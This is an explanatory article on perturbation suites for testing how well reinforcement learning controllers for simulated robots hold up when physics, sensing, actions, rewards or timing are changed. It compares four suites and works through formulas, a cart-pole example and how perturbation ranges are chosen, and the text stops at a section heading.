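# Standardized perturbation suites for testing the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers

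## Why controllers are tested under changed conditions

A perturbation suite is a published set of simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and specified changes to those tasks, such as a heavier torso, a slippery floor, a delayed sensor reading, or a push. Researchers use a suite to measure how much of its skill a controller keeps when conditions differ from those in training, and to compare controllers under identical changes. The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves at a task by trial and error.

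### Controllers, returns and the standard tasks

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it receives an observation (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its body parts), sends back an action (torques for the joints) and receives a number called the reward. The controller, or policy, is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training adjusts the controller to increase the return.

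In Walker2d, a widely used example, the controller drives six hinges on a two-dimensional figure with a torso and two legs. According to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the task, the default time between actions is 0.008 seconds. The reward combines a fixed bonus for every step the figure stays "alive", a bonus that grows with forward speed, and a deduction for control effort. A controller with a high return has therefore learned to stay up and move fast without wasting torque.

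A control task can be formally described as a Markov decision process. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, define this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition function is the important part for robustness because it includes the effects of physical properties such as mass, limb length, friction and damping. Making the torso heavier, for example, changes $p$ but not the actions or the reward function. The nominal task is the version with default physics, sensing and timing.

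Most of the work discussed here starts from one of two collections of nominal tasks, both run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), nearly all tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 per step and last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 for tasks as different as balancing a pole and making a humanoid run. The other collection began in 2016 as part of OpenAI Gym. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor, which contains eleven MuJoCo robot tasks, including Walker2d. Returns in this collection have no common scale, which was one reason for building the Control Suite, according to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021).

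### What a high return leaves open

Researchers usually test a controller in the same simulator they trained it in. The masses, friction and time step are the same in every episode, and often only the starting position varies. Tassa and colleagues vary the start to rule out memorised "rote" solutions. This stops a controller from replaying one fixed sequence of movements, but it doesn't detect a controller that works only with one particular body and floor.

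The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* records that, before version 5 of the tasks, a bug gave a two-footed robot a friction value of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right. Anyone who trained a controller on that robot was training it to walk with uneven grip, and a gait that pushed off mainly from the left foot could have scored very well. Nobody could tell from the return alone whether a gait depended on the mismatch, so checking would have required changing the friction and testing the controller again.

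Errors in the simulation raise the same worry. A simulator advances in small discrete steps, and this approximation can leak energy or become unstable. Tassa and colleagues note that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting such faults, an observation they trace to Karl Sims in 1994. They therefore ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the design until they were satisfied that the physics was stable. This is sensible, though it can only catch the exploits that those agents happened to find.

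In the nominal task, observations are accurate and up to date, and actions take effect immediately. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, note that physical systems have sensor noise, delays, and ordinary wear and tear. Any of these can lead a controller to make wrong decisions, and a controller that has only received accurate, up-to-date readings has had no chance to learn to handle noise or delay.

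Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained controllers on four unmodified Control Suite tasks with D4PG, a strong standard algorithm, until performance settled. They then varied physical quantities such as the length of the pole on a cart, the length of a walker's thigh or the friction of the floor. In many cases, the trained controller failed completely.

However, the experiments in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) needed unusually large changes of mass and friction because ordinary reinforcement learning withstood smaller ones. A high nominal return is therefore some evidence of general control skill, though weak. How weak seems to depend on the task, the quantity changed and the size of the change, so testing is the only way to find out.

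### Worst case and average case

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a walker that learns on carpet and must later cross ice. There are two common ways to define good performance across both surfaces, and a perturbation suite can reward either.

Write $P$ for one version of the physics, $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of versions under consideration, and $J(\pi; P)$ for the expected return of controller $\pi$ under $P$. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes $J(\pi; P_0)$, where $P_0$ is the nominal physics. The robust objective, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, state it, is

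$$\max_{\pi} \; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi; P).$$

The inner term, inf, is a controller's lowest expected return across the different versions of the physics. It stands for the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when the set of versions is finite. The chosen controller is the one whose lowest expected return is highest.

Domain randomization, a training method that redraws the physical parameters at random from a range, usually once per episode, pursues an average instead:

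$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})} \big[ J(\pi; P) \big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over the set.

Ranking controllers by average return can give a different order from ranking them by worst-case return. In an invented example, controller A returns 950, 900 and 100 on carpet, wood and ice, while controller B returns 650, 640 and 600. A has the higher average, 650 to 630, but B has a much higher worst-case return, 600 to 100.

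Whether the average or the worst case is the better measure depends on what is known about the conditions a controller will meet. An average needs a probability for each condition, and a uniform distribution is usually chosen for convenience rather than based on measurements of, for example, how often robots meet ice. Pinto and colleagues object to the average for this reason, and expect many of the controllers it produces to fail in a different environment. The worst case needs only the limits of the set of conditions, not their probabilities, but one extreme condition that no machine will ever meet can then determine the ranking. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark that worst-case training tends to give overly conservative controllers. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) built a suite around the worst-case objective, but they acknowledge that domain randomization has worked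 convincingly in applications.

Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the mean and the worst case. It averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. As the fraction shrinks, the measure approaches the worst case, and when the fraction includes every outcome, it equals the ordinary mean. Pinto and colleagues took this measure as their starting point.

Zouitine and colleagues distinguish a static model of uncertainty, in which the physics stays fixed throughout, from a dynamic one, in which an opponent chooses the transition at every step after seeing the state and the action. A test that sets the torso mass for a whole episode measures robustness to static uncertainty. A controller can do well on such a test and still be vulnerable to an opponent that changes its attack from step to step.

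### One paper, one test

Before standardized suites existed, researchers who proposed a robust training method also devised the test for it. The best-known case is the 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues, which introduced RARL, a method that trains two agents together. The protagonist learns the ordinary task, while the adversary learns to apply forces at chosen points, such as a walker's feet, and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that a wrong mass or friction value affects a body much as an extra force would, so a controller that withstands the adversary's forces should also withstand such errors.

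"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) tests controllers on Gym tasks with mass and friction values that differ from the defaults used in training. This is a frozen-policy test, meaning that the controller doesn't change after training. The tests varied the torso mass of three running and hopping robots and the mass of a balancing pendulum, then the friction coefficient, and for two of the robots, mass and friction together on a grid. They excluded the swimming robot because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it. The baseline was TRPO, a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary. Its return fell significantly when the friction changed, while RARL's fell less. RARL also scored clearly higher for most combinations of mass and friction.

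This experiment is a reasonable test of one idea against one baseline, but comparing RARL with later methods is difficult because later papers kept the general pattern and changed the details. *Robust Predictable Control* multiplied body masses and friction by constants, with the larger changes mentioned above. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested RARL and other methods by freezing each finished controller and training an adversary against it for 200 episodes. Papers continued to set up their own tests after the first suite appeared in 2020. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) has its own joint grid of mass and friction, with normalized returns averaged over 10 training runs.

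Readers cannot compare these results across papers. "More mass" means a heavier torso in one paper and a rescaling of the model's body masses in another. One paper reports raw returns and another reports normalized returns. Raw returns also do not combine across tasks, because their scales differ. The best baseline controllers of Pinto and colleagues scored 358 on the swimmer and 5,418 on the walker, so the walker score would dominate a plain average. The nominal tasks have changed too. The Farama Foundation warns that training results on the Ant and humanoid tasks are not directly comparable between version 4 and earlier versions, because the simulator changed. An author who wants a fair comparison must rerun every competing method, and Chen and colleagues describe those methods as scattered across separate implementations and training pipelines.

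Researchers who design their own tests can also, without bad faith, choose ones that favour their method. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, complain of "distinct, one-off environments" that can be narrow or over-fitted to the algorithm under test. An author who finds that every method survives a 20 per cent change in mass will naturally try 50 per cent, and will tend to stop where the new method looks different from the old ones. How robust a method looks can also depend on the kind of test. When Pinto and colleagues attacked their finished controllers with freshly trained adversaries, RARL did better than the baseline, and they attribute this to its having trained on similar adversaries. In the 2021 paper that froze the controllers, RAP, a relative of RARL that trains against a population of adversaries, learned to balance a pendulum with an adversary present but then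 failed the task against a worst-case adversary.

### The four suites and their parts

A shared suite takes at least some of these choices out of the hands of the person proposing the method. Four suites are the main cases:

- March 2020: the Real-World RL suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, adds delays, noise, faulty sensors and changed physics to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.
- June 2024: RRLS, by Zouitine and colleagues, takes six MuJoCo tasks and supplies each with sets of physical parameters to vary and with adversarial forces.
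- February 2025: Robust-Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues, covers more than sixty tasks and can disturb the observations, the rewards, the actions or the environment itself.
- October 2026: RobustRLlib, by Chen and colleagues, joins a library of 17 robust algorithms to an evaluation over 273 perturbation configurations.

A suite in this sense has six parts. The task is the nominal job, such as walking. The perturbation is the specified change to the task's physics, observations, actions, rewards or timing. The perturbation range runs from the lowest to the highest value the changed quantity may take. It is known as an uncertainty set in the robust RL literature and corresponds to $\mathcal{P}$ in the formulas above. Test conditions are the values within the range at which the controller is run. The score summarizes the resulting returns for comparison, for instance by their mean or minimum.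 Baselines are existing algorithms whose results on the suite can be compared with those of new algorithms. Suites differ most in their baselines. Chen and colleagues count no robust algorithms evaluated in the Real-World RL suite, and four each in RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium.

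## How a suite attaches a perturbation to a control task

A suite perturbs a task by running extra code somewhere in the loop between the simulator and the controller. At step $t$, simulated sensors report the simulator's true state $s_t$ to the controller, and simulated motors carry out the controller's action $a_t$ while the physics advances to $s_{t+1}$. Some of this extra code is a wrapper, which sits between the controller and the simulator and alters what passes between them. Changing the physics requires access to the simulator itself.

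### Where each kind of perturbation enters

Chen and colleagues classify perturbations by where they enter the task and give a formula for each. In the formulas below, a tilde over a symbol marks a quantity that a perturbation may have altered, $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $\theta$ stands for the perturbation's settings, such as the spread of a noise distribution.

An observation perturbation enters between the simulator and the controller:

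$$\tilde{o}_t \sim O_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{o}_t).$$

The controller $\pi$ acts on the altered reading $\tilde{o}_t$, while the true state stays the same. The simplest case adds a fresh random number to each reading at every step. RobustRLlib also has a bias operator, which draws an offset once and holds it for the whole episode. A controller with memory can average out independent noise over several steps, but not a constant offset. The suite's adversarial operator searches a small range around the true reading for a value that changes the controller's output. It only works on controllers that are differentiable networks without recurrent memory.

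An action perturbation enters between the controller and the motors:

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim A_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The simulator clips any command that exceeds the motors' limits, so the effect of perturbing a command depends on whether the suite does it before or after clipping. Suppose the limit is 1, the controller commands 1.5, and the perturbation subtracts 0.2. If the subtraction comes before clipping, the result is 1.3, which the simulator clips to 1, and the perturbation has no effect. If it comes after, the motor receives 0.8. A controller that habitually commands more than the motors can deliver would look immune to perturbations applied before clipping. RobustRLlib includes tests of both kinds.

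A physics perturbation changes the transition function:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

A perturbation to the dynamics changes the next state that a given state and action produce. Such perturbations include altered masses, friction and gravity, outside forces such as wind or a push, and small random disturbances to the state. Unless a suite adds the altered parameter to the observation, the controller can detect the change only through its effects on movement.

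A reward perturbation changes the feedback:

$$\tilde{r}_t \sim R_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Corrupting the reward matters only during learning, because a trained controller does not use the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore corrupt it while the agent trains, then test the resulting controller on the nominal task. A formula of the same form applies to safety costs, a second signal that some tasks use to penalize dangerous behaviour.

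Timing perturbations need three formulas, one each for late readings, late actions and irregular control:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \mathcal{I}(\mathcal{H}_t,\, t-\delta_o), \qquad \tilde{a}_t = a_{t-\delta_a}, \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P_0^{(\kappa_t)}(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t).$$

In the first formula, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is a time-stamped history of readings and $\mathcal{I}$ interpolates within it, so a delay $\delta_o$ can be shorter than a control step. A control step on the one-legged hopping robot lasts 8 milliseconds, so a 4-millisecond delay gives the controller a reading halfway between the current and previous ones. In the second formula, the motors execute the command from $\delta_a$ steps ago. In the third, $\kappa_t$ is the number of small simulator steps for which the motors hold one command. For the hopper this is normally four steps of 2 milliseconds each, so an extra 4 milliseconds would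 raise the number to six.

For a controller without memory or randomness, delaying actions and delaying observations by the same number of steps are almost the same test once the episode is under way, because in both cases the motors apply an action chosen for an earlier state. The choice of delay matters to an agent that is still learning because it changes the reward. For a delay of $n$ steps, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the reward as $r(s_t, a_{t-n})$ when actions are late and $r(s_{t-n}, a_t)$ when observations are late.

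The last kind, which Chen and colleagues call semantic shift, changes the appearance or the meaningful layout of a scene. Recolouring an object, dimming the light or blurring the camera changes only $O_\theta$. Moving the goal can change the observation, the physics and the reward together. Appearance changes can affect only a controller that takes camera images as input, and most of the standard walking tasks do not use a camera.

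Gu and colleagues divide the same loop into fewer parts. Their "observation-disruptor" alters the state and reward the agent receives, $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$ and $\tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t)$. An "action-disruptor" gives $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$, and an "environment-disruptor" replaces the nominal physics and reward function. Their objective sums the rewards that the environment produces, before the observation-disruptor alters them, so an agent that learned from corrupted rewards is not scored on them.

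### Arguments, wrappers and model files

The Real-World RL suite sets its perturbations when a user loads a task. The user passes a dictionary of settings for each kind of perturbation. One dictionary, `delay_spec`, gives the delays for actions, observations and rewards, each as a whole number of steps. The suite implements each delay as a buffer that releases items in the order they arrived. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold aimed to let people start experiments within minutes by changing a few lines of code.

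A second dictionary covers noise and faults. It can add Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation to observations or actions. It can also drop a value, replacing it with zero for a set number of steps, or leave it stuck at its last value. Each component of the observation has an independent chance of failing. The same faults are available for actions, so a user can simulate a motor that cuts out. Zero is an awkward replacement because it is often an ordinary reading. If a pole's angle reads zero, the pole appears upright, and the controller cannot tell from that value alone that the sensor has failed.

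The suite also repeats actions. If a computer is too slow to process every observation, the controller can choose a new action only at every $k$-th step, and the motors repeat its last action in between. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues distinguish this throughput problem from latency, in which every decision arrives late, and model latency with the action delay.

Another setting adds dummy values unrelated to the task to the observation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This lengthens the controller's input, so a network trained on the walker's 18 values cannot accept the 28 that result from adding ten dummy values. The setting therefore tests learning and cannot be applied to a controller trained without the dummy values.

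For rewards, the suite offers a mixture:

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c,$$

where $r_b$ is the ordinary task reward and $r_c$ counts the safety constraints satisfied at that step, such as keeping the cart within a stretch of track. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 shifts the agent's incentive from the task to the constraints. This changes what the agent should do, so it is a different sort of test from noise in the reward signal.

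Physical changes depend on the robot, because a cart has no thigh to lengthen. The suite supports these:

- cart-pole: pole length, pole mass, joint damping and slider damping
- walker: thigh length, torso length, joint damping and contact friction
- quadruped: shin length, torso density, joint damping and contact friction
- humanoid: joint damping, contact friction and head size

A single item on this list may change several physical properties. By default, MuJoCo computes a part's mass from its volume and density, so a longer thigh is usually also heavier.

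RRLS exposes the physics more directly through two methods that Zouitine and colleagues add to the standard Gymnasium interface. `get_params` returns a task's current physical parameters, and `set_params` writes new ones into the running MuJoCo simulation. The RRLS README gives examples of changing parameters at the start of an episode with the reset call and during an episode with `set_params`. The available parameters are mostly the masses of named body parts and the friction of the floor. A second group of settings applies forces at fixed points, such as the hopper's foot, following the experiments of Pinto and colleagues.

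Three wrappers build on this interface. The first does domain randomization, with uniform draws unless the user supplies another rule. The second gives an adversary its own actions, which change the physical parameters within a permitted range. The third mixes two actions. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar{a}$, the motors receive

$$a_{pr} = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\bar{a}.$$

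With $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent's command of 0.5 and an adversary's command of −1 give $0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35$. Because the adversary cannot push harder than the motors allow, this disturbance is milder and more physically plausible than an arbitrary outside force. But this method cannot represent forces the motors could not produce, such as a sideways shove to a robot whose motors only bend its knees.

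In Robust-Gymnasium, the user chooses a task, a disruptor and its mode, and when to apply the disruption. Two of the four modes, random and adversarial disturbance, are available for every disruptor. The other two are available only for the environment-disruptor. Internal dynamic shift alters the robot, for instance by lengthening its torso, and external disturbance alters its surroundings. In one door-opening task, for example, a second robot arm obstructs the first. Not every task supports every disruptor, so the advertised total of more than sixty tasks overstates how many a user can run any given test on.

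A code example in Robust Gymnasium's *Environment Disruptor* changes a robot's body more crudely than RRLS does. It draws new values for joint damping and friction and writes them to the XML file that describes the robot. MuJoCo reads such files when it loads a model, so the new values take effect only after a reload. To change the robot's shape, the code draws all three coordinates of every body part's position from one common range. This replaces the original proportions instead of scaling them, and a wide range could produce a body that no longer resembles the robot in the nominal task.

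RobustRLlib keeps Robust-Gymnasium's random-noise interface and describes every perturbation in a single record with seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, optional schedule and seed. The source is where the perturbation enters the task, and the factor is the exact quantity it changes. The mode is how the change is generated, for example randomly, adversarially or as a fixed value. The magnitude is the distance from nominal, the resampling rule and schedule govern changes over time, and the seed makes the random draws repeatable. One hopper record changes the actuator gear, the multiplier that converts a command into joint torque. Its source is dynamics, its factor is gear, its mode is non-stationary, and its schedule lowers the gear steadily from full strength to 80 per cent over 1,000 steps. Another record applies a 60-newton push to the torso in a random direction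 for 12 steps out of every 250.

This format makes experiments easier to replicate because the record specifies the shape of the noise, how often it changes and which random sequence produced it, all of which a description such as "noise of 0.1 on the observations" omits. The format also separates the description of a perturbation from the simulator, so a developer can support a new simulator by writing one adapter that translates the fields into that simulator's commands. Chen and colleagues did this for Isaac Lab, which runs many simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor, and for a two-armed robot whose controller works from camera images and language instructions.

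### When the values change

The same change in friction can be a very different test depending on when it happens. The Real-World RL suite keeps physical parameters fixed within an episode and updates them after a chosen number of episodes. It offers eight schedules:

- `constant`: the parameter keeps its starting value.
- `uniform`: each update draws a new value from anywhere between a minimum and a maximum.
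- `random_walk`: each update adds a random Gaussian step, up or down.
- `drift_pos` and `drift_neg`: the value moves randomly in one direction only, upward or downward, and stays at the limit once it gets there.
- `cyclic_pos` and `cyclic_neg`: the value moves in one direction, then jumps back to the opposite limit and starts again.
- `saw_wave`: the value climbs to the maximum, falls to the minimum, and repeats.

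Dulac-Arnold and colleagues intend the cyclic schedules to resemble equipment that wears down until someone repairs or replaces it. Slow change also gives a learning agent a chance to adapt, which independent uniform draws do not. These distinctions largely disappear in a frozen-policy test. If the controller carries nothing over between episodes, their order does not matter, and a drift schedule amounts to a list of separate fixed conditions.

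Changes within an episode are harder for a frozen controller, since it may have to keep walking as they happen. RobustRLlib can vary a perturbation's magnitude over an episode as a ramp, a sudden step or a sine wave, and can trigger pushes at intervals. Robust-Gymnasium lets a disruptor act at every step, once per episode, or at fixed or random intervals. RRLS keeps the parameters fixed during an episode in its default test, but `set_params` or the adversary wrapper can change them at any step. This lets RRLS move from the static model of uncertainty to the dynamic one, in which an opponent reacts to the current state.

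### Five steps of cart-pole

A small invented example shows how delay, noise and a dropped reading work together. Take a pole balanced on a cart and keep track only of its lean $x_t$, in radians, positive to the right. Left alone, the lean grows by 20 per cent per step. A push on the cart in the direction of the lean brings the pole back:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 0.5\,\tilde{a}_t.$$

The controller pushes in proportion to its reading, $a_t = \tilde{o}_t$. Without perturbations, each step shrinks the lean to 70 per cent of its previous value, so a pole that starts at 0.100 is at 0.017 after five steps.

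The suite can also add an action delay of three steps, Gaussian observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one dropped reading at step 2. No command has completed its delay during the first three steps, but the buffer must still send one. At step $t$, RobustRLlib sends $\tilde{a}_t = a_{\max(t-\delta_a,\,0)}$, where $\delta_a$ is the delay, so it repeats the initial command until the next one is due.

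| Step | True lean | Noise | Reading, and command issued | Command executed | Next lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | +0.05 | 0.150 | 0.150 (from step 0) | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.045 | −0.12 | −0.075 | 0.150 (from step 0) | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.021 | dropped | 0 | 0.150 (from step 0) | −0.100 |
| 3 | −0.100 | +0.04 | −0.060 | 0.150 (from step 0) | −0.195 |
| 4 | −0.195 | −0.08 | −0.275 | −0.075 (from step 1) | −0.197 |

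The first command is sensible when the controller issues it, but it is still running three steps later. By step 2 the pole has passed upright, and the same push is tipping it over to the left. The dropped reading does no harm until step 5, when the resulting command of zero reaches the motor while the pole leans at −0.197 and needs a firm push. Checking only the moment of the sensor fault would miss this effect.

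The start-up rule determines which way this pole falls. If the buffer sent zeros for the first three steps, the same noise draws would leave the pole leaning 0.159 to the right after step 4. The order of the perturbations also matters. Here the drop overrides the noise, so the reading is exactly zero. If the noise came afterwards, the controller would receive a random number near zero. RobustRLlib removes this ambiguity by applying combined perturbations as an ordered list, each with its own random stream.

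Noise of 0.1 is large in this example because it equals the pole's starting lean, and at step 1 it gives the reading the wrong sign. The same noise would be negligible on a joint velocity that ranges from −10 to 10. One of RobustRLlib's noise operators therefore scales each sensor's noise by that sensor's usual spread, $\sigma_i = c\,\hat{\sigma}_i$, with the same constant $c$ for every sensor.

### Coverage compared

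| Suite | Tasks | What it can perturb | When values change | Software base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | 4 in the published experiments | Physics, observations, actions, reward mixture; delays to actions, observations and rewards | Physics between episodes; noise every step; sensor faults for a set number of steps | DeepMind Control Suite |
| RRLS | 6 | Physics, including applied forces; actions | At reset or between episodes; within an episode through `set_params` or an adversary | Gymnasium with MuJoCo |
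| Robust-Gymnasium | Over 60, in eleven sets | Physics, observations, actions, rewards, layout and appearance | Every step, every episode, or at intervals | Gymnasium, robosuite and other task collections |
| RobustRLlib | 14 | Physics, observations, actions, rewards, timing, layout and appearance | Fixed, per step, per episode, or on a schedule within an episode | Gymnasium tasks, Isaac Lab and a two-armed robot simulator |

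The table shows what the software offers. Chen and colleagues count more strictly, crediting a suite with a perturbation only if the suite has published results for it. Of four basic targets (observations, actions, physics, and rewards or costs), they find two in RRLS, three in the Real-World RL suite and all four in the other two suites. They find tests of delay only in the Real-World RL suite and their own. They mark latency as absent from Robust-Gymnasium, although Gu and colleagues mention time delays as a cause of inaccurate observations. The two papers share two authors, so Chen and colleagues probably did not misread the other paper.

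A suite with more perturbation targets can still lack perturbations that another suite offers. The Real-World RL suite can simulate dropped and stuck sensor readings, which are common faults in physical machines. RobustRLlib came out six years later and gives "missing or imperfect feedback" as one reason to perturb observations, but its index of operators has no entry for a dropped or stuck sensor. Someone who wants to test these faults would need to use the older suite or write the operator themselves.

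### What the operators leave out

For walking robots, the largest gap in the suites' coverage is contact. When a foot meets the floor, MuJoCo uses solver settings, separate from friction, to compute how stiffly the two surfaces push apart and how quickly the motion dies down. These settings only approximate real materials. robosuite's *Sim-to-Real Transfer* documentation describes a tool that can vary them, so the change is technically easy. However, friction is the only contact property that the Real-World RL suite can perturb, the default parameter sets in RRLS contain only friction, masses and forces, and Gu and colleagues describe changes to gravity, wind, friction and body shape. RobustRLlib can multiply or set any named parameter and might be able to change the solver settings that way, but none of its listed configurations for the standard control tasks does so.

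Tassa and colleagues warned that learning agents exploit faults in the simulation. A gait that depends on an unrealistically springy floor would be an example, and it could pass every friction test in these suites. Robust-Gymnasium takes twelve of its tasks from robosuite, so a user could in principle add contact changes to those tasks with robosuite's own tool.

RRLS has a single "world friction" value, so the whole floor becomes slippery at once. This works well for Pinto and colleagues' walker, which learns on carpet and later meets ice, if the walker is entirely on ice. It can't represent the moment when the front foot is on ice and the back foot is still on carpet, because even calling `set_params` halfway through an episode changes the grip under both feet together.

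The suites also mostly omit damage to the robot's structure. They can imitate a weak motor by lowering its gear, and the Real-World RL suite can imitate a dead one by setting an action to zero for many steps. Gu and colleagues mention a malfunctioning leg as a danger in their multi-agent tasks, where several controllers each move part of one robot, and disturbing one of those controllers comes close to that case. But none of the operators described in the four papers removes a body part, as would happen if a leg snapped at the knee and the robot lost a joint, a foot and the contacts that foot would have made.

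The Real-World RL suite also oversimplifies sensor failures by having each reading drop out independently of the others. On a physical robot, several sensors often share a cable or circuit board, so one loose connector can cut off every reading from a leg at once. If each reading has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting to fail at each step, six particular readings will start to fail together about once in a trillion steps.

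## How the size of each perturbation is chosen

The limits a designer sets on the size of each perturbation strongly affect a suite's results. A controller that keeps a walker upright when its torso mass rises by 2 per cent may fail when that mass is halved. Designers have chosen these limits by running sweeps, copying ranges from earlier papers, or tuning ranges until training worked. They could also base them on measurements of physical machines.

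Ranges are easier to judge as multiples of the default value. RRLS, for example, varies the torso mass of its HalfCheetah robot between 0.1 and 7.0 kilograms. The default is 6.36 kilograms, so the range runs from 0.016 to 1.10 times the default. The torso can therefore lose almost all of its mass but gain only about 10 per cent.

### Sweeping until performance falls

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues designed their perturbations so that a user can adjust each one from no effect to very difficult. To find useful sizes for delays, noise and sensor faults, they trained two strong algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes under each setting, with five runs per setting. They delayed actions and observations by 0 to 20 steps, and rewards by 0 to 100. Returns fell as the delays grew, and delaying actions lowered them about as much as delaying observations. Delaying rewards had much less effect. Performance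 dropped significantly only when the reward delay reached 100 steps, except on the humanoid, where it degraded quickly.

They then picked three values from each sweep for the suite's Easy, Medium and Hard tests, which apply many perturbations at once. For the Easy test, they chose values at which an agent facing that perturbation alone still performed close to its best.

| Perturbation | Sweep | Easy | Medium | Hard |
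|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 0–20 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 0–20 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 0–100 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Gaussian noise on actions and on observations (standard deviation) | 0–2.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensor, dropped sensor (chance per step; duration in steps) | 0–0.7; 0–50 | 0.01; 1 | 0.05; 5 | 0.1; 10 |
| Action repetition (steps per action) | 1–20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
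| Added dummy observations | 0–100 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The steps between levels are less even than they look. Take the sensor faults. If a working sensor fails with probability $p$ at each step and stays out for $d$ steps, the share of time it spends out of order is

$$f = \frac{pd}{pd + 1 - p}.$$

Each reading is missing 1 per cent of the time at Easy, 21 per cent at Medium and 53 per cent at Hard. The numbers for stuck and dropped sensors are identical, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that small amounts of sticking did less harm than small amounts of dropping. They define an action repetition of 1 to mean that the controller chooses a new action at every step, so Easy, which uses this value, involves no repetition.

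The suite measures delays in control steps, so the same setting produces a longer delay for a controller that acts less often. Nine steps last 72 milliseconds for a controller that acts every 8 milliseconds and 180 milliseconds for one that acts every 20. The settings in the table are the same for all four robots, although some robots tolerate perturbations better than others. In the action-repetition sweep, the four-legged robot held up better than the walker and even the cart-pole, which the researchers attribute to the four-legged robot's natural stability.

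For physical quantities they worked the other way round, starting with the tests in which they changed the physics under finished D4PG controllers. They used the results to choose, for each robot, a quantity that seemed likely to change the best way of moving, and then set four ranges of increasing width for new agents to train on. The first three serve again as the Easy, Medium and Hard ranges. Here they are as multiples of the defaults in the paper:

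| Robot and quantity | Default | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 1.0–1.11 | 1.0–1.78 | 0.67–2.44 | 0.44–3.11 |
| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–3.2 | 1.0–5.6 | 1.0–8.0 |
| Humanoid, joint damping | 0.1 | 6–8 | 5–9 | 4–10 | 1–12 |

At level 4, the quadruped's shins range from their normal length to eight times that length. Wear or manufacturing error would not change a robot this much, so level 4 is effectively a test on a family of different robots. If shin lengths are drawn uniformly from this range, the average is 4.5 times the normal length, and only about 3 per cent of draws fall within 20 per cent of normal.

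The humanoid row looks wrong. With a default damping of 0.1, the easiest level would start at six times the default, and only the hardest level would include the default. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues kept the same figures in the journal version of the paper. The first three ranges are centred on 0.7, which suggests that whoever set them took the normal value to be near 0.7. If that were the true default, the easiest level would run from 0.86 to 1.14 times the default, much like the cart-pole's. Someone with the suite installed could settle the matter by loading the humanoid and reading its joint damping. Until then, it is unclear whether the humanoid's Easy test is a mild change or a severe one.

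The cart-pole settings contain a smaller discrepancy. The paper's text gives an example range of 0.5 to 3.0 for pole length, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which matches none of the four levels.

When the quantity drifts from episode to episode, that standard deviation controls how far the value moves at each update. For pole length, it rises from 0.02 at level 1 to 0.2 at level 4. If each move is the absolute value of a normal draw, the average move is about 0.8 standard deviations, so pole length changes ten times faster at level 4 than at level 1. A poor result on a level 4 task with drift could come from the wider range, the faster change, or both.

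Sweeping helps designers find the range over which performance changes. A designer who guessed could easily choose a range in which every controller succeeds or every controller fails. But the levels then depend on the algorithms used in the sweep. "Hard" in this suite means hard for D4PG and DMPO in 2020, and a better algorithm could make the same setting easy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also did not describe a fixed rule for turning a curve into a limit, such as stopping where the return has fallen by half, so another group that ran the same sweeps could reasonably choose other levels.

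### Taking ranges from earlier papers

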